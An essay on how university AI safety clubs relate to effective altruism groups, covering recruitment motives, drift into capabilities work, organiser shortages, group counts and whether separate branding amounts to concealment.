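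Most people have mixed motives. In *Post 45* (2022), Neel Nanda wrote that his main goal in working on AI safety was to reduce existential risk, but that he found it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and social approval. Spending time around effective altruists helped because they made the work feel high-status. In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025), he still called himself an effective altruist.

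In *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, Jeyapragasan wrote that his impression from people he had met was that impartial altruism was not the main motive for a large portion, and maybe a majority, of those working full-time on existential risk from AI. He also had the impression, with low confidence, that the most involved students asked how they could most reduce the risk rather than which part of the problem was most stimulating. If he was right, a technical pitch can bring in students who come to care about the risk, so how a club advertises doesn't reliably indicate its members' motives.

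### Pitching the risk without the philosophy

Nanda thought EA courses spent too much time on moral philosophy. He proposed to rest the case on two claims: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that pandemics have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent. He thought these claims were strange enough, and that each further claim might lose more listeners. He was sceptical of total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the total amount of wellbeing, and he cared more about people alive now than about the distant future. He said these disagreements with other effective altruists made almost no difference to what he did.

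Two months later, Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) made much the same argument. He cited researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Anyone under about 50 could therefore die from it, along with everyone they know. He saw no reason to start by asking people how much they value their descendants in the year 30,000. He thought longtermists and thoughtful people who plan only for the next hundred years rarely disagree about what to do.

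Both posts give good reasons to leave longtermism out of an introduction, but both still appeal to altruism. Nanda opens the pitch with people who saved millions of lives, such as the plant scientist Norman Borlaug, and asks how someone might do good on that scale.

In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023), who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist EA community, wanted to attract people whose motives had little to do with EA. She imagined that people already working on existential risk lost their memories and then learned of the danger again. She doubted they would recruit others by first teaching them effective altruism. She thought they would more likely say that a few people were doing something reckless that might kill you and your family, and that it would be noble to stop them.

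Zabel also gave the best evidence against her own proposal. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA, and she knew of relatively few who had been drawn in by the risk alone, although this seemed less true by 2023. But EA had put much more effort into recruiting, so its success doesn't show that recruiting people through the risk alone would have failed. She wanted to shift a moderate amount of effort to that approach for a few years while EA recruitment continued.

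Her readers were divided. Nick Laing expected many people to agree with a pitch about risk but few to devote their lives to it, and suggested testing this by starting a group without drawing on effective altruists. The independent clubs that Chin and Rodskog help to found come close to that test. Ollie Base argued that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had reduced their message to "effective charities are a bargain", they would still have recruited donors but might have taken much longer to notice AI.

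William MacAskill made a related objection in his reply to Alexander. He preferred to promote goals rather than means, because people recruited to a means may abandon it or pursue it badly. For example, someone who eats less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which does nothing for animals. He thought some people recruited by the risk alone might decide that the benefits of AI to people alive now outweigh a small risk, and then try to speed up AI. Others might move to an arbitrary new job if progress slowed and the danger seemed to recede. Progress has not slowed so far, and MacAskill (2025) called it very rapid in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*.

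The pitch also depends on the risk being high. One reader of Alexander's post observed that if the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years were only one in a thousand, a longtermist would still rank it at or near the top of their priorities, but someone who discounts the future might not. He added that arguments for a high probability are brittle, and that his own estimate came mostly from a feeling built up over years of work. A club that relies on fear therefore has to convince students that the probability is high, which even specialists struggle to defend.

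### What one person can expect to achieve

A large risk gives everyone a reason to want somebody to deal with it, but not necessarily a selfish reason to spend their own career on it, since they will be just as safe if other people do the work. One of Jeyapragasan's own doubts was that insufficiently altruistic people might notice how small their chance of contributing was, and leave.

Suppose a career in AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Alexander valued a reduction of that size at 7,000 lives, based on the 7 billion people then alive. A student who cares about everyone equally would be very happy with that result. If she cares only about herself and twenty relatives and friends, the same career would save an average of about 0.00002 lives among them, and she could do more for them by persuading one of them to stop smoking.

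But few people are that selfish. If she cares about each stranger a thousandth as much as about herself, the career is worth about seven lives to her. Modest concern for others is therefore enough to justify it, and a club doesn't need to find impartial members. Curiosity and a good salary help too. A student who would enjoy a safety job as much as any other gives up nothing by taking it, so even a tiny chance of preventing a disaster is a bonus.

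Altruists who set aside the distant future may also hesitate. A commenter on Nanda's *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* supposed that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points costs $100 billion. Counting seven generations of 8 billion people, the commenter put this at about $1,780 per life saved, compared with about $4,500 for a good malaria programme, and thought the AI figure was too uncertain for so small an advantage to justify changing careers. Another commenter put the cost of the same reduction below $10 billion.

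Whom we count matters as much as the price. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, the reader's price comes to $12,500 per life, which is worse than the malaria programme, while the lower price comes to $1,250, which is better. Someone who takes Nanda's advice and leaves future generations out of the pitch is therefore relying on a cost estimate that nobody can check.

Another commenter objected that working on an important problem is not enough, because people also need a good plan for reducing it. Many people in the field doubt that all of its research helps, and some think careless work makes things worse. On that view, a recruit's judgement matters a great deal, and that judgement may depend on their motive.

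### Koehler's case for openly moral reasoning

Arden Koehler runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, which now focuses on helping people make AI go well. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) argued that her team should still teach EA ideas and encourage people to join the movement. She wrote the memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people involved in running EA, and published it on 25 September 2025 with anonymous comments from other attendees. Her argument is the most developed recent reply to the view that motives don't matter, though she was not writing about student groups.

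Her first premise was that the work needs people who can change course. Nobody yet has a reliable method that only needs more staff and money, so people have to keep asking whether what they are doing helps. She considered the objection that research agendas are now taking shape. She agreed that this was somewhat true in areas such as computer chip regulation, but pointed out that other dangers, such as small groups using AI to seize power, had received attention only recently.

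Koehler then argued that the work needs a movement that reasons in openly moral terms. Advanced AI could raise questions that common sense doesn't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights. The field is also full of money, hype and power, and a moral community can reward people for resisting them. She added that behaving well without talking about morality is much easier in familiar situations, where experience has already shaped our instincts, than in a world that AI has transformed.

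EA, in her view, is at least somewhat good at both. Its goal of doing good effectively is so abstract that its methods are always open to revision, and effective altruists have come up with new moral ideas such as longtermism and concern for invertebrates. Here are her ratings of the alternatives, which she called tentative because she doesn't know the other communities well:

| Community | Able to change course | Openly moral | Develops new moral ideas | Focused on AI |
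|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| Rationalists | Yes | Less than EA; more concerned with reasoning well | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety professionals outside both | Doubtful | Doubtful | Mostly not | Yes |
| School of Moral Ambition, a newer movement | Possibly | Yes | Not yet | No |

Finally, she saw a case for a new movement with all four qualities, but she thought it would be slow to build and likely to fail. One of the anonymous commenters agreed that there was too little time.

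The argument is stronger as a case for certain habits than as a case for EA. Banerjee's account of Columbia shows that an EA group can encourage deference instead of flexibility. Koehler herself said that adding EA's qualities to the AI safety community would be a reasonable strategy, one she could imagine adopting. A club could do this on a small scale by discussing AI rights or the pressures of working at an AI company. MacAskill wanted effective altruists to take up neglected subjects such as AI welfare and AI persuasion, which would also suit these discussions.

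However, one anonymous commenter doubted that teaching achieves much, and thought EA materials work mainly by attracting people who already like such ideas and connecting them with each other. Someone replied that Koehler's materials often do strengthen a half-formed interest. If the first commenter is right, an AI safety club can't make up for recruiting less altruistic students by adding a session on ethics, and an EA group's narrower appeal is part of what makes it useful.

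Another commenter thought that people did not currently need EA to see why AI safety matters, but that this would be true only briefly. In this commenter's view, people once had to be unusual to take the danger seriously, and soon they will face difficult choices about what kind of future to build with AI. A third observed that many of the people most excited about AI safety had come through EA, even after other routes had become available.

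Eli Rose, who funds both EA and AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, supported the memo. When he started in 2020, there were few concrete proposals for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and EA seemed necessary to get people thinking about them at all. The field has grown since, but he doubted that people had already found every important project. He believed that effective altruists in AI safety still outperformed others on average, for example in founding new research agendas.

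Rose's opinion is some evidence because he sees many grant applications, but he gave no figures. He also says EA motivates him, so he may rate most highly the kinds of work that effective altruists value. David T raised this problem about a similar claim in the comments. If "top-tier" AI safety work means the jobs that EA organisations steer people towards, finding effective altruists in those jobs is unsurprising.

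Not everyone in the field needs the qualities Koehler describes. An engineer with a clear task and a good manager can do useful work out of curiosity alone, whereas someone who chooses a research agenda or founds an organisation has to decide what is worth doing. Similarly, Jeyapragasan thought many people in the field did not need to be altruistic, but he wanted those running a club to be strongly motivated to reduce existential risk, because otherwise the club was unlikely to set priorities well. A club can therefore recruit members with many different motives, provided it is more selective about its president.

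### Drift into capabilities work

Capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, is a good test of whether motives matter because it uses many of the same skills as technical safety work. A student who learns to train neural networks in a safety club can take that knowledge to a capabilities team. Curiosity gives her little reason to refuse, since both jobs are interesting, and fear may fade once she has friendly colleagues and a good salary. A student motivated by impartial concern should be less likely to make the move.

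In 2023, commenters on *AI safety field building vs EA CB* guessed at how often this drift happens. Jeyapragasan had written that a club could produce more than ten median capabilities researchers for every safety researcher and still do good overall, though he wasn't sure. When a reader asked for the actual ratio, someone guessed about one capabilities researcher per twenty safety researchers, with a range from one per ten to one per fifty, but didn't really trust these numbers.

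Others thought the estimate was too favourable. One doubted that the share going into capabilities was that low. Another knew of people who had come through AI safety programmes and then worked on capabilities because they couldn't find safety jobs, or didn't want them. A third had heard participants in a research training programme joke that they would have to work on capabilities too. One commenter suggested that a cohort should at least not worsen the field's overall ratio, which he put at roughly twenty capabilities researchers to one safety researcher.

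Here is what each ratio would mean for 100 club members who become AI researchers of one kind or the other:

| Capabilities to safety | In capabilities | In safety | Source of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 2 | 98 | Favourable end of the 2023 guess |
| 1 to 20 | 5 | 95 | Central guess |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 91 | Unfavourable end, still too low for one reader |
| 10 to 1 | 91 | 9 | Jeyapragasan's guess at what might be acceptable |
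| 20 to 1 | 95 | 5 | A commenter's guess for the whole field |

None of these figures is based on follow-up data. But the guesses are so far apart that the conclusion would still hold if the critics were right about drift. Even if half the cohort went into capabilities work, the ratio would be far below the one Jeyapragasan thought acceptable.

His threshold therefore matters more than the exact amount of drift. It implies that one more safety researcher does at least ten times as much good as one more capabilities researcher does harm. The argument is that capabilities research already has far more people, so each newcomer adds less. If a field has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 of each improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This is plausible for typical researchers, but a better ratio helps little if the 500 new capabilities researchers also bring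 dangerous systems closer.

Averages also obscure the few members who have the most influence. One critic of AI safety recruitment says it led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and thinks it may have done more harm than good if those companies are included. A common reply is that anyone who blames recruitment for the companies should also credit it with the movement to address catastrophic risks. Either way, a club of 100 that includes one future founder could do more good or harm through that person than through the other 99 members.

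The closest thing to career data comes from MATS, a research training programme. One analysis of its alumni found 49 per cent working on alignment or related safety research, another 29 per cent doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 per cent working on capabilities. Excluding the independent researchers, one person worked on capabilities for every 35 in safety. Someone at MATS has also given a ratio of one to eight, based on its long-term career records. The ratios may differ because alumni move from safety to capabilities over time, or because the two counts classify jobs differently.

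Both MATS figures are much better than Jeyapragasan's threshold. But MATS selects people who are committed enough to do full-time research, so its figures are a poor guide to undergraduates who join a reading group. No student club seems to have published a comparable count. Georgia Tech's total of 15 or more covers only placements in AI safety, so it leaves out any member who took a capabilities job.

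It is also unclear whether altruists drift less than other people. Noah Birnbaum, commenting on Koehler's memo, thought that time spent in EA before AI safety was substantial but imperfect evidence that someone had not joined for status or power. By contrast, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called EA's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". She thought young effective altruists feared that opposing the AI companies would make them seem unsophisticated. Ben West replied that in his experience effective altruists made up less than a quarter of trust and safety teams at leading companies, but more than 80 per cent of the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. Elmore accepted that there was other work to do, but said that in practice the companies attracted most of the talent.

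They disagree partly about what counts as drift. Elmore objects to safety jobs at companies that build frontier AI, but the 2023 commenters would probably have counted those jobs as safety work. A club that shares her view would conclude that more of the same graduates had drifted.

Students' altruism also makes little difference when there are too few safety jobs. One of the 2023 commenters concluded that more safety organisations would do more good than persuading individual students to care. Still, an altruistic student who can't get a safety job has a reason to look at other causes, while one who only wanted to work on neural networks will probably take whichever AI job is available.

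## What separation does to the effective altruism group

The EA group is usually the place on campus where students can look at causes other than AI safety. Organisers worry about what will happen to this group as AI safety becomes more popular, and they use the word "dilution" for two opposite fears.

One fear is that if AI safety stays inside the EA group, it may take up more and more of the group's events, money and attention until the group is effectively an AI safety club. Signs of this would be that members interested in other causes leave sooner than the rest, or that the committee has stopped running events for them. Finding that most members prioritise AI wouldn't be enough to show this, because they may have compared causes and concluded that AI matters most.

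The other fear is that if AI safety moves to its own club, the EA group may lose its best organisers and many of its members, and those who remain may no longer know what the group is for. The clearest evidence would be organisers resigning from the EA group to run the new club, or applications falling after the club opens but not at similar universities without one. A general decline in EA groups would be weak evidence, since FTX's collapse and the funding cuts affected all of them at about the same time.

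A group could suffer both in turn. AI safety could take over first, and then nearly all the active members could leave together.

### MacAskill's worry about takeover

William MacAskill described the first fear in 2023, in a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee's account of Columbia. He was "pretty worried" that, if things continued as they were, AI safety would end up "eating EA". He thought AI safety was now big enough, and getting enough attention, to have its own movement. Global health and farm animal welfare had movements before effective altruists took an interest, and so to some extent did pandemic preparedness. In his view, AI safety had developed more within EA and overlapped with it much more. If AI safety had its own institutions, he thought, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good and offer several possible answers.

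He was very worried about the danger from AI over the next five to ten years and wanted significantly more resources for AI safety. But he thought EA would still have a great deal of value if AI progress slowed, if AI safety was no longer neglected, or if the case for it turned out to be wrong in important ways. He also thought there were other ways to help the world, whatever happened with AI.

The first of these has not happened. A commenter elsewhere thought the second was already under way in 2023. Six months earlier, the commenter would have estimated that the number of people working on AI safety was in the high hundreds, but governments had since begun hiring and people from many other disciplines were joining.

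The best evidence of AI safety taking over student groups comes from two former organisers. Banerjee wrote that every highly engaged effective altruist he knew had settled on AI safety, except people who were already committed to animals or had studied biology. The reader who had left a club after helping to restart it said that it "basically felt like an AI safety club". The president and almost all the regular members focused on AI safety and mostly wanted to start reading groups about it. The reader and a partner started a philosophy group, which eventually stopped meeting.

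The second account meets the stricter test because someone with other interests left. But people who leave unhappily are more likely to write about their experience than people who stay, so these accounts can't show how common takeover was.

Other readers suggested how it could happen unintentionally. A donor who wants to reduce poverty can pay for bed nets directly and doesn't need many new recruits. Reducing existential risk depends more on finding people who can work out for themselves what needs doing, so a funder may get more from community building there. One reader warned that funding for recruitment alone could then fill the community with people who work on existential risk. Another called the policy self-fulfilling, since nobody would learn what a community focused on poverty could achieve if nobody tried to build one. Student groups could, for example, encourage members who care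 about poverty to take well-paid jobs and donate.

A sceptic thought that everything except AI safety already looked like an afterthought, and had heard that only about 10 per cent of Open Philanthropy's money went to causes outside longtermism. Others replied that most of its money had always gone to causes outside longtermism. The sceptic then said that money for building the EA community, unlike money for charities' direct work, did seem to favour longtermism. Student groups depend on community-building money, and at least some of CEA's money for supporting them has come from a programme concerned with global catastrophic risks, which fits the sceptic's view.

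### Barnes's proposal and the people it might help

Later in 2023, Tom Barnes proposed a similar separation in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. Instead of the two growing into each other, he wanted AI safety to recruit from the AI and machine learning communities, and EA to grow in other causes and as a movement about its own principles. Ideally, EA would come to relate to AI safety as it already did to animal welfare and global health. He called this rough speculation and was very uncertain about it.

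One reply supported him by comparing EA to a university or a signpost. People come to learn how they could do the most good, and may then leave to do it. Someone who cares about global development doesn't have to take part in EA, and eventually the same would be true of someone who cares about AI safety. New students would keep arriving, so some people would have to stay to explain the options. On this view, an EA group that loses members to an AI safety club may be doing its job, if enough organisers stay.

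Other replies concerned people who work on global health. One commenter had met several at EA conferences who were no longer sure they belonged there. They can easily leave, because EA is a tiny part of their field. The commenter estimated that effective altruists spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. The first figure is about 0.6 per cent of the second.

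Another person, who had something to offer only to people in global health, asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth applying. The organisers expected about 10 per cent of attendees to focus on global health and development, and aimed to devote about 15 per cent of the content to it. The applicant took this to mean 100 to 150 people and was satisfied, but would have hesitated at half that number.

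These reports of discomfort come from a few people. The commenter who raised the problem suggested that CEA check whether people interested in global health were attending fewer conferences, enjoying them less or returning less often than others. Total attendance doesn't show this. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that attendance at CEA's main conferences rose from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025, but the growth could have had any cause.

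A critic of Barnes's diagrams thought that the impression that AI is taking over EA could itself drive people away. Newcomers who see an online forum full of posts about AI will conclude that EA is about AI, and those with other interests will feel they don't belong. People who struggle to find a job may switch to AI because that is where the funding is. The critic also expected a community focused on AI to have more men and more people with technical degrees.

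AI safety may also have lost people through its association with effective altruism. Another commenter had met someone at a 2023 EA conference in London who only learned that AI safety would be discussed there when somebody suggested attending after an AI safety course. The commenter thought the field had missed chances to grow because it lacked an identity of its own.

However, one commenter, writing about what advanced AI would mean for animals, wanted the causes to overlap even more. They thought effective altruists who had worked on animal welfare could contribute a lot to AI safety. An EA group with members from both causes is a good place to start such work.

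### The case for keeping AI safety inside

One reader of MacAskill's comment agreed that takeover was a serious risk but rejected the remedy. The reader had come to prioritise AI safety by following EA principles, and thought that pushing the work of people who had done the same out of EA would betray the movement. The reader also saw effective altruists' early concern about AI risk as evidence that their way of thinking worked.

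Instead, the reader wanted to put more effort into teaching the principles. The reader had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops as intense as the retreats Banerjee described. Many of its staff were convinced that existential risk was urgent, but the reader never heard them discuss how participants should apply the techniques to AI safety. If this account is right, a group can run persuasive events without steering people to a cause, though its organisers need some restraint.

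The reader also asked what a separate movement would involve in practice. One person suggested AI safety conferences, university groups and local meetups. They predicted that most attendees would come from EA at first and that the two communities would slowly diverge. Another person worried that this would make each community less intellectually diverse. The first person expected plenty of AI safety people to keep coming to EA conferences.

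The reader then clarified that people who were convinced by arguments about AI and cared little for EA should build their own movement. But it seemed "obviously backwards" to the reader to protect EA by taking money and organisers' time away from it.

MacAskill and his critic both wanted EA to survive as a broad movement, and neither objected to AI safety clubs run by people outside it. They disagreed about whether effective altruists should put their own effort into separating AI safety from it. On a campus where the only people able to start an AI safety club already run the EA group, the question is whether those few students should spend their free time on a separate club.

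### Two groups and too few organisers

In autumn 2024, CEA accepted 97 organisers from 66 EA university groups into its mentoring programme, about one and a half per group. The ratio was the same at the ten universities that received extra support from CEA that year, which had 15 organisers in the programme. Some groups probably had other organisers who didn't take part in the mentoring, but many could have been left without an organiser if one person had resigned.

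A few strong organisers also seem to account for much of what EA groups achieve. In CEA's 2022 census, the 13 groups with the most deeply engaged members all had paid organisers whose hours added up to at least one full-time job. CEA pointed out that these groups might have been funded because they were already successful.

McCurdy advised people to do whichever job they would do excellently, within reason. She thought a great EA organiser wouldn't necessarily make a great AI safety organiser. An AI safety club needs someone who knows the subject well, enjoys machine learning and can hold a conversation with a professor. A student can be strongly motivated to help others without finding neural networks interesting. But students can learn the material or run a club focused on governance, and much of the work in any club is collecting email addresses and making sure things happen on time.

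She also told organisers to think about who else could do each job. An organiser who stays with the EA group might meet someone there who is better suited to running the AI safety club, and a successor might run the EA group less well. This matters as much as the organiser's own talents. Suppose Maya can help six students a year into valuable careers by running the EA group, or five by running an AI safety club. Her replacement at the EA group would help two. These invented numbers give four possible totals:

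| | Another student could run the AI safety club and help four | Nobody else would start the AI safety club |
|---|---|---|
| Maya stays with the EA group | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 |
| Maya moves to the AI safety club | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 5 = 7 |

Maya should stay with the EA group if somebody else can run the AI safety club, and otherwise move to the club. This assumes that the two groups don't compete for members. McCurdy's comparison of an excellent EA group with a mediocre AI safety group is a good reason to stay only if the organiser would be mediocre at running the AI safety group or has a capable colleague who could run it.

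AI safety clubs have trouble keeping organisers too. According to *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, organisers have often gone on to the most impactful careers of anyone in these clubs. It therefore advises students who already do impactful research not to give up research time for more organising. Clubs that follow this advice will regularly need new organisers, and an EA group is an obvious place to find them. If McCurdy is right that EA groups attract careful thinkers, people who want such thinkers to run AI safety clubs have a reason to keep the EA groups going.

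Separate groups may still be run by very few people. At Penn in 2026, Hazem was running the EA group while trying to restart the AI safety group. In *Community organizers, make AI do your dishes*, he describes spending tens of hours reading old emails and files because he had no proper handover. He now uses an AI chatbot for scheduling and reminders, and finished over 80 per cent of the planning for 2026–27 in about two and a half hours. This could make it easier for one student to run two groups, but the chatbot saves much less time on getting to know members, which he thinks is the only part of organising that matters.

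### Whether one kind of group crowds out the other

McCurdy pointed out that EA groups had themselves crowded out almost all of the student groups that universities used to have for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. She concluded that anyone who wanted EA groups to survive alongside AI safety groups might need to work at it.

The precedent is a better warning about what can happen to a single subject, such as AI safety, inside a broad group than about what separation does to the broad group. In that case the broad group absorbed the narrow ones, whereas the present fear is that a narrow group will draw people away from the broad one. Some of the change was also deliberate, as Giving What We Can chapters became EA groups. In theory, a subgroup devoted to giving could have done everything a chapter did. But one person with experience of EA groups said it had been hard to gather enough people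 interested in giving, and suggested that the cause was the groups' emphasis on careers, longtermism and demanding courses.

McCurdy suggested having both kinds of group at the 5 to 15 leading universities for AI, to avoid both losses. The AI safety groups would work with graduate students and professors. The EA groups would concentrate on comparing causes and look for people who care deeply about the world, rather than recruit as many people as possible. CEA would keep helping students start EA groups elsewhere, which might reach people who would otherwise never find these ideas. She added that someone would have to champion those groups.

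Her plan would give the EA group a clear purpose but a smaller audience. The group would also have to give up its most popular subject at the universities where that subject attracts the most students, so the plan works only if enough people would still come to compare causes.

The EA group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separated even more thoroughly, setting up four other clubs during 2022–23, including ones for animal advocacy, biosecurity and AI safety. In its own review, the group estimated that this led about nine more students to consider high-impact careers in a single semester than would otherwise have done so. The main advantage was that the university gave the new clubs additional opportunities for outreach. But the group's identity and social life fragmented, and the organisers worried that the new clubs would drift from their original values.

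The fragmentation is modest evidence that separation depleted the EA group, and the nine students are likewise modest evidence that it was worth it. Both come from people assessing their own project. The EA group did survive. EA UW–Madison's *Introductory Programs* page lists a seven-week introductory fellowship and refers students with other interests to the independent clubs.

### EA groups since 2022

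There is no reliable count of EA student groups over time. According to CEA's *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023), the number of known active EA groups of all kinds rose from 233 in late 2020 to 362 in January 2023. The underlying census found 150 university groups and another 25 that served both a university and a city. The number of university groups had roughly doubled in two years, so it was still growing quickly when the first AI safety clubs opened. CEA expected fewer new groups in 2023, mainly because funding fell after FTX collapsed.

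CEA has not done as detailed a count since. An EA website listed 284 EA groups in summer 2026, but the list includes non-university and inactive groups and leaves out others. Hazem first wrote that only seven EA university groups were "established", then corrected this to "in the tens" on 31 August. People disagree partly because they set different standards for "established". Depending on the standard, one person with local knowledge could count 5, 10 or 20 such university groups in Germany alone.

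The number of university groups in CEA's mentoring programmes is the closest thing to a time series. The 2023 figures come from Joris and colleagues and combine the programmes for new and existing groups.

| Period | University groups CEA mentored |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 83 |
| Autumn 2023 | 81 |
| Spring 2024 | 63 |
| Autumn 2024 | 66 |
| August 2026 | 72, with interviews still under way |

CEA's own decisions could explain the drop in 2024, which coincided with the growth of AI safety clubs. CEA had raised its standards because funding was short, and it stopped guaranteeing pay to organisers of new groups. It accepted 63 of the 90 groups that applied in spring 2024, and the 27 it did not accept outnumber the 18 by which the total fell. The 2023 figures also include a few AI safety groups, which later had their own programme. Kairos accepted 31 groups in its first round as an independent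 organisation.

Figures from the Netherlands look worse. In *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, a February 2024 discussion, James Herbert of EA Netherlands reported that university course completions fell after 2022. The country's total, which includes a national course and an online one, rose from 45 in 2021 to 402 in 2022, then fell to 298 and to 190 in 2024. But 2022 looks like an unusual peak, and 190 is still about four times the 2021 figure. Nobody seems to have checked whether students joined AI safety clubs instead.

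CEA's pilot programme is more informative, because it covers universities where the EA group has strong competition. The universities are Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Penn, Oxford and Cambridge. Harvard and MIT have had AI safety clubs since 2022, and Yale and Columbia now have them too. CEA wanted each EA group to have, by June 2027, at least eight highly engaged members in every graduating class who were taking significant action because of EA principles. It also wanted at least 50 students a year at each university to complete an introductory fellowship.

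Li and colleagues give totals for the pilot groups and for the larger set of groups that receive CEA's ordinary support:

| | Pilot groups, 2024 | Pilot groups, 2025 | Other groups, 2024 | Other groups, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at introductory events | 205 | 638 | about 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| Introductory fellowship graduates | 113 | 235 | about 650 | about 700 |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | about 200 | about 275 |

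The number of fellowship graduates more than doubled at the pilot universities and rose by about 8 per cent elsewhere. EA groups can evidently grow on campuses with well-known AI safety clubs, at least when they get a lot of help. The extra help and a low starting point could explain the faster growth. If the pilot still had ten groups, 235 graduates would be about 24 per group, less than half of CEA's target. The totals don't show whether the groups at Harvard and MIT did better or worse than the others.

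In 2025, CEA revived several EA groups at the pilot universities, including Stanford's. CEA had used Stanford's 2020 group as a model of what the pilot should achieve, so the group had declined a long way. Stanford AI Alignment opened between 2020 and 2025 and may have taken some of the EA group's members or organisers. But FTX also collapsed in that period, and nearly all of the 2020 undergraduates would have graduated by 2025. At Penn, the AI safety group lapsed rather than the EA group.

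CEA's chief executive and chief of staff connect the general decline with the FTX scandal, and describe their strategy as a response to the danger of a downward spiral after it (Zach and Oscar, 2026). Participation in CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025 at each level of involvement they measured. AI safety groups also multiplied in those years, so their growth did not prevent EA's recovery, though it could have slowed it.

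### The purpose of an EA group without AI safety

CEA chose a version of the separation MacAskill had wanted. Its board had been open to other directions when it was looking for a new chief executive, but in August 2024 Zach announced that CEA would take a "principles-first" approach, promoting EA's ways of thinking without committing to one cause. CEA gave this approach as one reason for spinning off its support for AI safety groups. That autumn, it acknowledged that single-cause groups were flourishing at many universities, but argued that students also needed somewhere to test their ideas and change their minds. It hoped EA groups would work with the specialised clubs and perhaps share rooms with them.

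In March 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards advanced AI. One critic said this amounted to announcing that the analysis of causes was finished. The critic saw many people who had called themselves effective altruists now saying only that they worked on AI safety, and student and city groups turning into AI safety groups. The critic accepted that not everyone had to advertise their connection to EA. But "AI safety" covers anything from preventing petty scams to preventing extinction, so people who stopped comparing causes might end up doing work that sounded right and achieved little.

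The critic illustrated this with a partly fictional retreat for a local group that had taken a neutral name but kept much the same causes. Only three or four of the 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan; the critic would have expected about 70 per cent at an older EA retreat. A talk about earning money to give away drew basic questions, as if nobody had heard the idea before. The invented details aren't evidence, but the story describes a form of takeover that wouldn't show up in CEA's figures, in which a group has plenty of members but has stopped practising effective altruism.

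An EA group that followed MacAskill's 2025 advice to take up neglected subjects such as AI welfare would still spend a good deal of time on AI, but on questions that the campus AI safety club may not have covered yet.

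## When separate branding becomes concealment

When effective altruists run an AI safety club, or an EA group mostly wants recruits for AI safety, the group's name leaves out something that some newcomers would want to know. Newcomers will still judge the group by that name. All publicity leaves things out, so organisers need some way to tell ordinary brevity from deception.

An AI safety club can keep quiet about its ties to effective altruism in four ways:

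| | What the organiser does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Doesn't mention EA because it has no bearing on what the audience is deciding | A poster for a talk on interpretability gives only the speaker, time and room |
| Avoidance | Leaves EA out because it would put people off | An organiser removes the funder's name from the website after a student complains about FTX |
| Evasion | Gives a misleading answer when asked | "We're just an ordinary student society" |
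| Denial | Denies a tie that exists | "We have nothing to do with effective altruism" |

Leaving out a group's link to effective altruism because it is irrelevant deceives nobody, but denying the link is lying. Evading a question about it is nearly as bad, because the person asking obviously wants to know and the organiser chooses words that will leave them with a false belief. Avoiding the subject is harder to judge, and this is what critics of AI safety clubs most often have in mind.

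### What a student would want to know

A first-year student deciding whether to apply for a club's eight-week course would reasonably want to know who pays for the club, who chose the readings and what the organisers hope participants will do afterwards.

A student may not care who bought the pizza, but a funder with strong views about AI who pays for an office and weekend retreats could affect which opinions she hears there. The readings matter because a beginner can't tell whether a syllabus represents a whole field or one school of thought within it. The organisers' hopes for her probably matter most, since they concern her own life. If the organisers want her to change careers, she should know that when they offer her career advice.

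A club can tell her all this without using the words "effective altruism". Putting "inspired by effective altruism" on every poster wouldn't be enough to inform her, because the phrase means nothing to most first-years.

The main argument against avoidance is that an organiser who leaves out a fact because it would put students off already believes it would affect their decision. But people are sometimes put off by things that are none of their business. Some students might avoid a club with a Mormon president, but nobody thinks the club has to print the president's religion on its leaflets. However, the president's religion probably doesn't affect the readings or the career advice, whereas ties to EA may well affect both.

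A reasonable rule is that a club can leave EA off its posters for any reason, as long as students can easily find out, before they commit to a course, who funds it, who chose the readings and what the organisers want. Anyone who asks about EA should also get a straight answer.

Covarrubias took a similar view in *Branding AI Safety Groups*, where he described branding as a way to communicate clearly and warned organisers not to use it to hide their intentions. He told EA groups that struggle to attract technical applicants not to hide EA's involvement. He also thought that clear publicity helps people the group isn't looking for, because it keeps them from joining something that will disappoint them.

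One of his readers compared this kind of tailoring to selling the same toothpaste in two tubes, one for white teeth and one for good breath. That is honest if the toothpaste does both. Similarly, a club can honestly advertise research to programmers and policy to law students if it offers both, but not if the "research" is a discussion group.

### How frank organisers want to be

At the 2024 workshop for AI safety organisers, participants voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk. They also voted 8 to 3.5 against the claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy".

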